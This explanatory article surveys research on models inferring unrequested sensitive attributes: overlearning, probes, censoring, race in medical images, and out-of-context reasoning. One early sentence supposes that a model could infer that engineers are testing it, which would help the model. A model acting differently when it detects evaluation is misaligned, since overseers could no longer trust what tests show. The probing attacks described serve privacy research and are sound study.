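# When narrow task models infer sensitive facts their operators never asked for

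## What does it mean for a model to infer something nobody asked for?

A machine-learning model trained or deployed for one narrow task can pick up facts outside that task. For example, in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small neural network to classify photographs of faces as male or female, without giving it any race labels. It was correct about 90% of the time. They then fed only the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer into a second program, which identified the person's race correctly 62% of the time. Always guessing the most common race would have been correct 43% of the time.

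The gender network is a narrow task model, a model with one bounded job. The operator of such a model is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets that job. Race is a sensitive attribute, a fact about a person that law or custom protects, as are health, religion and identity. A narrow task model may also infer a strategic fact, one whose disclosure would give an advantage to a rival, an adversary or the model itself. Examples include a weakness in a country's defences, which would help an adversary, and the fact that engineers are testing the model, which would help the model.

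### Objectives, representations and probes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers repeatedly feed it examples with known answers, measure how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the gap. The measure of the gap is called the training objective. For the gender network, the objective measured only how well it answered "man" or "woman". It included no reward or penalty for picking up race.

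Each photograph entered the network as 7,500 numbers (50 by 50 pixels in three colours), and successive layers reduced these to 64 in the last hidden layer. Any list of numbers that a model computes from an input before it produces an output is a representation. Song and Shmatikov write the network as an encoder E, which turns an input x into a representation z = E(x), followed by a classifier C, which turns z into the answer. Training scores only C's output, so z can also contain a lot of other information, as long as it doesn't make the answer worse.

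To find out what information z contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen attribute from a model's representations. They run the finished model, without changing it, on faces whose race they know, and record z for each one. They then train the probe to predict race from z and test it on new faces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, gives the simplest kind of probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction ŷ. A successful probe shows that the attribute is decodable from the representation, but not whether the model uses it.

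### Recoverable, represented, acted on, stated

Saying that a model "inferred" someone's race can mean several things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. The fact may be recoverable, meaning an outsider can extract it from the model's internal numbers. The model may represent the fact, meaning its own processing has worked it out and put it in a form that later steps could use. The model may act on the fact, meaning the output would have been different without it. Or the model may state the fact.

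Recovery requires the least evidence, only a probe that beats guessing on unseen examples. The race result meets that standard. It doesn't clearly meet a higher one, because the 43% baseline is the score for a blind guess, and a photograph of a face contains information about race before any network processes it. Recovery can still be harmful. Some systems split a model between a phone and a remote server so that the phone sends z instead of the photograph, but whoever receives z can then run a probe on it.

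To show that a model represents a fact, a probe must do more than beat chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, the score that a simple reading of the input achieves, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The measure is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers, (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Garg applied it to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal numbers of the chat model Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted short runs of words and characters in the conversation, with no access to the model, scored 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish whether the model represents its user. The measure can also support a claim that a model represents something. Probes for whether a statement is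 true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.97 where the text-only floor was 0.49. With the ceiling set at 1, they covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94% of the gap.

The probe can also mislead. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly labeled inputs as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence about the model. They also prefer simple probes, since a complex one may compute the attribute itself from partial information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, gives the same warning.

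Scholars do not agree on what "represent" should mean. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word into three levels. An internal state may merely carry information, carry it in a usable form, or play a part in what the system does. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must do much more processing before that information is usable. Some writers reserve the word for the strictest level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the model use the information and that an experimenter be able to cause a predictable mistake by inserting it where it does not belong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to building a particular task into the definition, because the resulting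 claims lose generality. The middle level is probably the most useful for unrequested inference, because an operator needs separate terms for a model that has worked out a patient's illness without using it and one whose answer the illness has changed.

To show that a model uses a fact, researchers have to experiment on the model. One method deletes the information and checks whether the output changes. If a linear probe found the attribute along direction w, researchers replace the representation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes the component of h along w. Another method copies that component from an input that has the attribute into the processing of one that lacks it. If the output shifts towards the attribute, the model uses the information. Both methods can go wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output after deletion does not prove that the model ignored the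 information, since it may hold a second copy or reach the same result another way, and that deletion may also damage neighbouring information.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment on a task that never mentions identity. Their language models had to recommend five films at the end of a chat that hinted at the user's race, gender or age without naming it, and some of the hints changed the recommendations. In one model, suppressing the internal direction associated with race lowered the share of race-associated titles by up to 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction had almost no effect. This was a heavy intervention, at five times the strength that exactly deletes the direction. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models work out who the user is. A chat that mentions Kwanzaa may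 change the film list through its topic alone, without the model inferring the user's race, and it is hard to tell from the outputs whether the model made that inference.

Anyone can read a statement in a model's output, but researchers often have to get the model to make it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies what it calls the user model, the set of inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. The researchers had a user describe liking the gym and heavy weights, then began the model's reply with a Wikipedia-style fact box that had a blank for gender. The model filled in "Male". This statement does not show that the model had inferred the user's gender before the blank appeared.

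The inference may also be false at any of the four stages, and a false inference can harm the person it concerns just as a true one can. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports an audit in which Llama-3.3-70B guessed users' gender from anonymised chat logs. The model classified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical topics with men.

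### Requested and unrequested

A model's inference is unrequested when neither the operator's task nor the operator's instructions call for it. Much of the best-known evidence concerns requested inferences. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of real Reddit users and told them to guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex; accuracy reached about 85% on the first guess. Such results measure what models can infer when told to, and do not show that a model draws the same conclusions while sorting complaints or recommending films.

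It is not always clear whether an inference was requested. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with a harmless public role and a hidden instruction to draw personal details out of its users. Those inferences count as requested because the operator asked for them, even though the users did not. Other tasks imply a request without stating it. A model that calculates a dose of medicine has to determine the patient's age even if its instructions don't mention age. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a model recommending films to a child may do better if it guesses that the user is a child.

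### Inference and memorisation

A model can also reveal a secret because the secret was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as a model's giving unusually high probability to a particular sequence from its training data. By that definition, a model cannot have memorised something it never saw. A model that repeats a hospital record it was trained on has memorised the record. Inference is different because the model reaches a conclusion that was in no document, as when it reads a stranger's shopping list and concludes that the stranger has diabetes.

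A model can reproduce text verbatim without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training text with matched text that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia passages, the language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings (a token is a word or part of one) from unseen text about 24% as often as from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was ordinary prediction.

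Memorisation and inference call for different remedies. Removing a record from the training data prevents a model from memorising it, but doesn't prevent inference, which, as Staab and colleagues note, can happen on any text given to the model. In their example, a Reddit user complains of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The fact about Melbourne came from training, but GPT-4 inferred the user's location from the complaint. Researchers have given such cases little attention. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48% were on the leakage of training data and 6% on the inference of personal attributes.

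### How weak clues add up

"Hook turn" is an unusually strong clue. Most clues are weak, and an inference that matters usually rests on several. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Suppose that 1% of people have some medical condition, so that before any evidence the odds for a given person are 1 to 99. Suppose too that 60% of people with the condition buy a certain product, and 30% of people without it. The purchase is then twice as likely if the person has the condition, and its likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

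new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

One such clue doubles the odds from 1/99 to 2/99, which is a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. Few people would call that a disclosure. Ten independent clues of the same strength multiply the original odds by 2^10, or 1,024. That makes the odds 1,024/99 and the probability 1,024/1,123, or about 91%.

Counting people gives the same answer. In a population of a million, 10,000 people have the condition, and about 60 of them (10,000 × 0.6¹⁰) will show all ten clues. So will about 6 of the 990,000 who do not have it (990,000 × 0.3¹⁰). Of the 66 people who match, 60 have the condition. The full set of clues identifies few of the people with the condition, since the other 9,940 lack at least one clue. Each absent clue multiplies the odds by 40/70, so someone with seven clues present and three absent has about a 19% chance of having the condition.

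All of this assumes independence: among people with the condition, and again among people without it, showing one clue must make another neither more nor less likely. Real clues tend to travel together. Someone who buys one product for a condition often buys the next one on the shelf, so the second purchase tells an observer little that the first did not. The ratio that counts for a later clue is its ratio among people who already show the earlier ones. If that is 1.2 for each of the nine later clues, the total factor is 2 × 1.2⁹, about 10, and the probability reaches only 9%. If the ten clues are one fact that ten databases happen to hold, it stays at 2%. A system that multiplied as though the clues were independent would report 91% every time, and would be badly overconfident. (Dependence can occasionally work the other way: a coded message and its key may each reveal nothing alone and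 everything together.)

In law, mosaic theory is the argument that individually harmless pieces of information can be harmful or revealing together. Governments use it to justify withholding such pieces, or classifying a collection of unclassified ones. In privacy law, the same argument supports limits on surveillance, because a long record of someone's movements in public can reveal details of their private life that no single sighting would.

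### A small classifier and a general model in a small role

Combining clues requires some knowledge of how strongly each one supports an inference, and narrow task models differ greatly in how much of this knowledge they have. The gender network learned only from labelled faces. It can output only two labels, so anyone who wants to get a person's race from it has to build a probe. A general language model can also be given a narrow task, such as answering commuters' questions for a transport company. Its instructions define the task, but its knowledge comes from a vast body of text on every subject. It can state an inference in words or act on it in many other ways.

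Mireshghallah and Li observe that before 2024, work on inferred attributes dealt mainly with leaks from internal representations, and that it has since turned to language models that infer attributes directly from text, which takes little technical skill to exploit. The transport company's model can connect a hook turn with Melbourne without a probe or further training, because that connection is already in its weights, whether or not the company has any use for it.

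## Why does training for one task teach a model other things?

Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network and six others for their 2019 study of overlearning, their term for a model learning attributes that are neither part of its training objective nor closely correlated with it. Their study was the first systematic account of the effect, covering photographs, text and medical records. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had given an earlier account for text alone in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, recovering the race, gender and age of Twitter users from networks trained on other tasks.

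Information about race can get into a gender classifier's internal numbers in two ways. Training may build features that respond to race because they also help tell men from women. Or the information may pass through from the photograph because nothing in the training removes it. Song and Shmatikov argue that networks build such features, while later experiments suggest that much of the information passes through. An operator can't keep out information that arrives with the input by choosing a more innocuous training task.

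### Seven tasks and seven attributes

Song and Shmatikov paired each of their simple tasks with an attribute that seemed to have little to do with it. Their attacker intercepts the representation on its way from a phone to a server. The attacker never sees the original input but can run the encoder, and trains a probe on a labelled set half the size of the training set. The probe has two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, which makes it more powerful than the simple probes Barez and colleagues recommend.

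The table gives the results on unseen data, with the score for always guessing the most common answer in brackets.

| Data | Task | Task accuracy | Attribute | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: records of 55,000 patients, age removed | Is the Charlson Index, an estimate of mortality, above zero? | 84.33% (66.31%) | Age, in nine bands | 32.52% (16.00%) |
| UTKFace: 23,000 faces | Gender | 90.38% (52.27%) | Race | 62.18% (42.52%) |
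| FaceScrub: 74,000 photographs of 500 people | Gender | 98.77% (53.53%) | Identity | 33.65% (1.42%) |
| Places365: 73,000 scenes | Indoor or outdoor | 91.41% (56.16%) | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 31.03% (1.37%) |
| Twitter: 46,000 tweets by 151 people | Author's age | 76.22% (45.17%) | Author's identity | 38.46% (6.93%) |
| Yelp: 39,000 reviews by 137 people | Review score | 57.81% (42.56%) | Author's identity | 33.09% (15.88%) |
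| PIPA: 60,000 photographs of 2,000 people | Identity | 77.34% (7.67%) | Whether two faces come from the same photograph | 87.95% (68.50%) |

Every attribute came out well above guessing. The obvious suspicion is that the task labels gave the attributes away, so Song and Shmatikov measured the association between the two with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (one label fixes the other):

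V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of examples, χ² measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the variables were independent, and k is the number of categories in the variable with fewer categories. They report low values for the six datasets where they calculated it, from 0.033 for Yelp to 0.149 for Health.

Two of these values cannot be right. Every person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender and V must be 1, but the reported figure is 0.044. V must also be 1 for Places365, because each kind of scene is either indoor or outdoor, but the reported figure is 0.052. Both numbers are close to what the formula gives if k is mistakenly taken from the larger variable, which is √(1/499), or about 0.045, for FaceScrub and √(1/364), or about 0.052, for Places365. In these datasets the attribute is therefore a finer version of the task label,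 a case that Song and Shmatikov meant to exclude. The FaceScrub result is still far from trivial, because someone who knew only a person's gender and always named the man or woman with the most photographs would be right at most 2.84% of the time.

The Places365 and PIPA results have a further weakness. Their networks started from layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs labeled by content, so the ability to tell a kitchen from a bedroom may have come mostly from that earlier training rather than from the indoor-outdoor task. UTKFace gives the cleanest image result. Its reported V is 0.035, and correcting for the same error would raise it only to about 0.07.

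In another experiment on UTKFace, Song and Shmatikov retrained the gender network on faces of a single race and then probed it with faces of four races. The probe's accuracy at predicting race was 61.95% when all the training faces were White, 61.99% when they were Black, 60.85% when they were Asian and 60.81% when they were Indian, compared with 62.18% when the training data included every race. A network that has seen only one race cannot have learned to separate races by comparing them. Song and Shmatikov take the result as a sign that the learned features are general. It would also be expected if information about race in the images passed through the network without being learned.

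### Trying to train race out

If a gender classifier has no need of race, engineers should be able to train it out. Song and Shmatikov tried the standard method, adversarial censoring, which adds an opponent to the training. The opponent is a discriminator D, a small network that tries to predict the sensitive attribute s from the representation z while the encoder E and the classifier C learn the task label y. All of them train on one objective:

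min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)]

The term log p(s | z) rises with the probability D gives to the person's true race. Training adjusts D's weights to raise this term and E's weights to lower it, so that E produces representations from which D predicts race badly. The term log p(y | z) rises in the same way with the probability C gives to the correct gender, which is the task. It has a minus sign, so E and C lower the total by getting gender right. γ sets how much hiding race counts relative to recognising gender.

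On UTKFace, censoring barely reduced gender accuracy, from 90.38% to 90.15%. Race accuracy fell from 62.18% to 53.28%, which is still nearly 11 points above guessing. Strengthening the censoring by raising γ made the attribute easier to recover on UTKFace and Yelp. The tradeoff was much worse on Twitter, where accuracy on the author's age dropped from 76% to 58%, while the probe still identified the author 34% of the time, down from 38%.

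Elazar and Goldberg had found the same problem with tweets. Their adversary, a network trained to predict the author's race from the encoder's representations, ended training at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so censoring seemed to have worked. They then trained a new network of the same design on the finished representations of the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. An encoder can meet its training objective by preventing one particular adversary from predicting race, without removing the information that a new network could use.

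Song and Shmatikov also tested a method with no opponent, which maximises

I(z, y) − βI(z, x) − λI(z, s)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The formula rewards a representation for what it reveals about the task label and penalises it for what it reveals about the input as a whole and about the attribute. On UTKFace it left race at 53.30% and cost two points of gender accuracy. On PIPA it brought the main task down from 77% to 30%. Yet on Places365 it nearly worked, cutting scene recognition from 31.03% to 2.29%, with guessing at 1.37%, for a loss of less than two points on the task. Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information. Their own figures support something weaker, that it often fails and that nobody can tell beforehand where.

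They then showed that censored representations still contain some of the information that censoring is meant to remove. The attacker trains a separate, uncensored network to predict race. The attacker then trains a small transformation T to turn each censored representation z into an imitation of that network's representation, z_aux, by minimising ‖T(z) − z_aux‖², and a probe predicts race from the result. On UTKFace, this raised accuracy after adversarial censoring from 53.28% to 59.38%, most of the way back to the original 62.18%. T receives only z, so the information must already have been in z, in a form that the first probe could not use. When the mutual-information method was used for censoring instead, the gain was only one point.

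Censoring has two limits even where it works. The discriminator needs examples of each value of the attribute, so it can't learn to detect race when all the training faces are of one race. Censoring one layer also leaves information exposed in others. After moderate censoring of the last layer of the FaceScrub network, an identity classifier that an attacker built on the third layer still beat a network trained from scratch by more than seven points. Censoring the first layer at full strength prevented this, but it lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, to about chance.

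### Complex data and general features

Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained to predict gender with one trained directly to predict the sensitive attribute, measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. The lower layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so early in training. A network seems to have to learn generic visual features before it can recognise anything in a face, which would explain why features learned for one task are useful for another.

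To explain the extent of this, they conjecture that complex data force a network to learn general features. Earlier theory held that large networks settle on simple solutions when each class contains few distinct kinds of example. "Man" is a simple class if the photographs show 25 men and a complicated one if they show 250, because the rule has to hold across many more faces. Features that work across so many faces will also be useful for other tasks. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on 50 people and another on 500, with the same total number of photographs. The 500-person network's representations moved further from those of a network with random weights. This fits the conjecture but is limited evidence for it, because the experiment measured how much the representations moved, not whether a probe could infer more about the person from them.

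### What an untrained network already contains

Song and Shmatikov compared their probes only with blind guessing. Two other comparisons would have better shown what the network learned from training. One is to train the same probe on the raw pixels. If it identified race 60% of the time, very little of the gender network's 62% would be due to training. The other is to run the faces through the same network before training, when its weights are still random. An untrained network scrambles its input, but a probe can often still recover information from it.

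In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested networks before and after training on artificial pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained each network to name one of these features and used a linear probe to look for all three. Each feature had seven possible values, so guessing gives 14.3%. Before training, a probe could already read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard image network. In a second set of pictures, large letters built out of small ones, a probe on the untrained network identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 4.3%. Training strengthened the feature the network was learning to name and weakened the others, though they stayed above chance.

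In these experiments, training for one task taught the network less about everything else. The gender network may likewise have learned less about race, and Song and Shmatikov's probe results don't rule this out.

Song and Shmatikov's other attack is better evidence that training creates reusable features. They took the lower layers of a trained network, attached a new classifier and retrained the whole network on a small set of examples labelled with the sensitive attribute, between 2% and 10% of the size of the original data. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch on the same examples. The retrained FaceScrub gender network was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the new one at recognising people, so gender training must have left features that helped with this task. The retrained Twitter network was 7 to 13 points more accurate at recognising authors. For race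 on UTKFace, the gain was only 0.3 to 4.7 points. Song and Shmatikov write that the retrained models always did better than those trained from scratch, but on Health they did worse in three of the five comparisons, by about a point or less.

Learning an attribute can also help a network directly when the training data link that attribute to the task. Elazar and Goldberg first trained a network to tell positive from negative tweets on data with equal numbers from Black and White authors in each class, so that race could not help. A second network could still identify the author's race from the first network's representations 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then skewed the training data so that one group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. Accuracy on the task rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, and accuracy at identifying race, still measured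 on balanced data, rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. (The race labels were guesses based on the author's dialect and location, which probably makes race easier to find in the text.) But in a network trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, the same kind of skew raised accuracy at identifying the author's age only from 59.4% to 59.7%.

A network is more likely to pick up a correlated attribute if that attribute is easy to read. When two features predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured the one that was more decodable before training: colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some cases an easy feature that predicted the label only weakly crowded out a harder one that predicted it better. An attribute that is visible all over an image is therefore a likely candidate for being learned when it correlates with the task.

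### Age, sex and smoking in the eye

Medical images often contain such attributes where doctors had not known to look. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. On 12,026 new patients, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years if everyone were assigned the average age. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and smoking much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.71. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks' estimates of long-term blood sugar were only slightly better than using the average for everyone.

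Poplin and colleagues also mapped the regions that most influenced each prediction. Eye doctors rated these maps without knowing what the network was predicting. The maps for age and smoking tended to highlight blood vessels, and those for sex the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A later study, *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), found much the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.95 for sex and between 0.56 and 0.69 for smoking, and an age error of 2.8 years.

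Poplin's networks show that retinal photographs contain information about these attributes that a network trained for something else could pick up. They are not themselves an example of overlearning, because they were trained to predict the attributes. In 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained separate networks to detect eye disease, skin disease and several chest conditions, froze them, and found that each one's last hidden layer contained significant information about the patient's age, race and sex.

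### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely assumed nobody could do. Networks trained to predict race on three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. They still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on a collection from a different hospital. Networks could also predict race from other kinds of scans, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

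Gichoya and colleagues spend most of the article looking for the cause. They tested how well each suspected explanation could predict race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density with age 0.61, and the patient's list of diagnoses at most 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, so they clipped the brightest pixels to hide it, but the AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.96. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital did about as well as before.

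They also could not find the signal in any one part of the image. Blanking out any square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square alone was nearly enough to identify race. After one kind of filtering, the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still identified race. On images shrunk to four by four pixels, it did slightly better than chance.

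The evidence against disease as an explanation is less clear than the rest. A network trained on data with diseases distributed equally across the groups had an AUC of 0.75, far below the ordinary network's 0.98. Some of the drop may be due to a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images. Still, disease may contribute more than a list of diagnoses can show.

Later work has found some of the sources. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites one study that predicted race from only the counts of light and dark pixels, and another that traced much of the signal to technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found most of the signal outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Networks could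 still predict race after the researchers had removed the heart from the images. For ultrasound, by contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex reliably from videos of the heart, but that race predictions carried over poorly between hospitals and seemed to depend on known confounders. Even without images, vital signs alone separated Black from White patients in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), with an AUC of 0.74, or 0.78 after exact matching on age.

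### Whether diagnosis teaches a network race

All of those networks were trained on race labels. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues tested for overlearning in *Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of the X-ray study. They trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that networks are likely to learn unintended cues about race, even when race has little to do with the diagnosis, and to use those cues in their decisions.

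In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the comparisons it lacked. They added the same new layer to four frozen networks of one design and measured how well it predicted race from the chest X-rays in CheXpert, one of Gichoya's three collections.

| Frozen network | AUC, White patients | AUC, Asian patients | AUC, Black patients |
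|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted as readily from an ImageNet network that had never seen an X-ray as from a disease network trained on tens of thousands of them, so learning to diagnose had added almost nothing. Garg's measure is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that a probe covers. For Black patients, if the floor is the untrained network's 0.67 and the ceiling is the 0.98 of Gichoya's dedicated race network on CheXpert, the disease network covers (0.78 − 0.67) / (0.98 − 0.67), or about 35% of the gap. If the ImageNet network is the floor, the disease network covers none of it.

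The second row of the table is also relevant to the single-race experiment with UTKFace, where restricting the training data to one race likewise hardly changed the result. Song and Shmatikov treated this as proof of how much a network overlearns. The X-ray networks have a more ordinary explanation. General image features are enough to separate the groups, whatever images they were learned from, and a probe trained with race labels can use those features to predict race. Faces may be different, but there is no untrained or ImageNet baseline for UTKFace to show by how much.

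Recent work has extended this to newer and larger networks. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed frozen networks with 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. Six of the networks had no overlap between their training data and the test images, and four of those six had trained only on natural images. Sex could be decoded with an AUC of 0.94 and race with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.90, but how well a probe could decode an attribute was a poor guide to how much the networks' diagnoses depended on it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a probe on one such network with three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience, on the same 480 X-rays. It found that the network's features contained more about the patients' sex, age and race than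 the radiologists could see. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026) takes the encoding as established and examines whether it predicts how easily an outsider can tell that a given patient's record was in the training data.

General training probably adds to the unrequested information a model learns. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compared a foundation model, a large network trained for broad use, with a network trained only to detect disease in the CheXpert images. The foundation model's representations differed more between men and women, and between racial groups. An operator who adapts a general model to a narrow task may therefore start with more unrequested information than one who trains a small network for that task.

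How much racial information a network retains also depends on how engineers prepare the data. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on frontal X-rays only, with one image per patient and random rotations and flips. A race probe on the frozen network scored only 0.64, and 0.62 on images from another hospital. These figures are not strictly comparable with Glocker's, because the test included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. They then cropped each image to a box around the lungs. This didn't change the race score at the original hospital, but at the other hospital the race score fell from 0.62 to 0.59 and the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race score further, to 0.57, and the diagnostic score to 0.70.

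## Can a model learn a fact that none of its training documents states?

Each X-ray in those experiments contained the information about race that a probe later found in the network. A language model can also learn a fact that no single training document contains, from evidence scattered across thousands of them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, a chat model from OpenAI, on the distances between various cities and a place called only "City 50337". When they asked the model which city this was, it could often correctly answer Paris, although none of the documents named it.

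This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses a conclusion that follows from its training data even though the evidence isn't in the prompt (the text the model is given). *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by Evans (2026), also counts deductions from a few separate facts. For example, a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born has probably combined two facts without writing anything down. City 50337 requires induction instead, because the model has to infer a single value from thousands of observations.

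### A hidden value and two kinds of text

Treutlein and colleagues define the inductive kind in terms of a hidden value z and two procedures that generate text from it:

training documents d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

test questions Q ~ φ_E(z)

Here z is the fact that City 50337 is Paris, φ_T generates statements about distance, and φ_E generates questions such as which country the city is in. Every document depends on z without stating it. The questions take a different form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The prompt includes none of the documents.

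The difference in form matters because a model could predict another distance correctly just by interpolating between the distances in its training data. To name a local dish, it must have connected the code with what it already knew about a real place.

### The City 50337 experiment

The experiment had five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), each with a random five-digit code. For each one, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't learn the location from a near neighbour. They asked about the distance and compass direction between the hidden city and each known city, using five wordings for each question, which made 5,000 examples. Another 45 examples compared the hidden city with the other hidden cities and with itself, bringing the total to 5,045 per hidden city. The researchers added up to 200 km of random noise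 to each distance and rounded it, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure it had memorised. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (continued training the finished model) on all 25,225 examples. They did this ten times, with different codes, known cities and wordings.

The fine-tuned models estimated distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. Asked for the name of the city behind a code, they were right 56% of the time. When choosing a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones coming from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. They could also pick out the right country from among its neighbours.

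A fine-tuned model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is famous. Comparing it with the original GPT-3.5 doesn't rule this out for open questions, because the original usually refuses to identify a code it has never seen. Treutlein and colleagues therefore shuffled the questions and measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the same answer when asked about other codes. A model that says "Paris" for every code does no better on the real question than on the shuffled ones. For multiple-choice questions, they used the original model as the baseline. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

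The researchers made the inference easier by explaining in every prompt that the codes stood for real cities and by hiding only well-known ones. When they hid Ankara instead, the models mistook it for Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city.

### Coins, functions and parities

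In one of four further tasks that Treutlein and colleagues ran, each document gave the result of a single flip of a biased coin, and the hidden value was the coin's chance of landing heads. That chance was 0.7 for some models and 0.8 for others. One head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so it takes at least 122 flips to choose correctly between the two values nine times in ten. When asked which value was right, all the models favoured 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin favoured it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of that preference to tell which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The flips had therefore measurably changed the models, even when they favoured the wrong answer.

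In another task, models learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless six-letter names. They could write correct Python definitions of most of them. They could also work out an input from its output, though the training data only went from input to output. They even managed x + 883, which probably didn't come up often in their earlier training. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When they had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%.

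A model can use a hidden value well and still describe it badly. In the discussion under the online post about *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model computed a function on inputs outside the training range and how well it defined that function. One model scored 82% on such inputs for the function 1.75x, but its definitions included 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x. An operator who asks a model what it has learned may therefore get a wrong answer even when the model uses the fact quite accurately.

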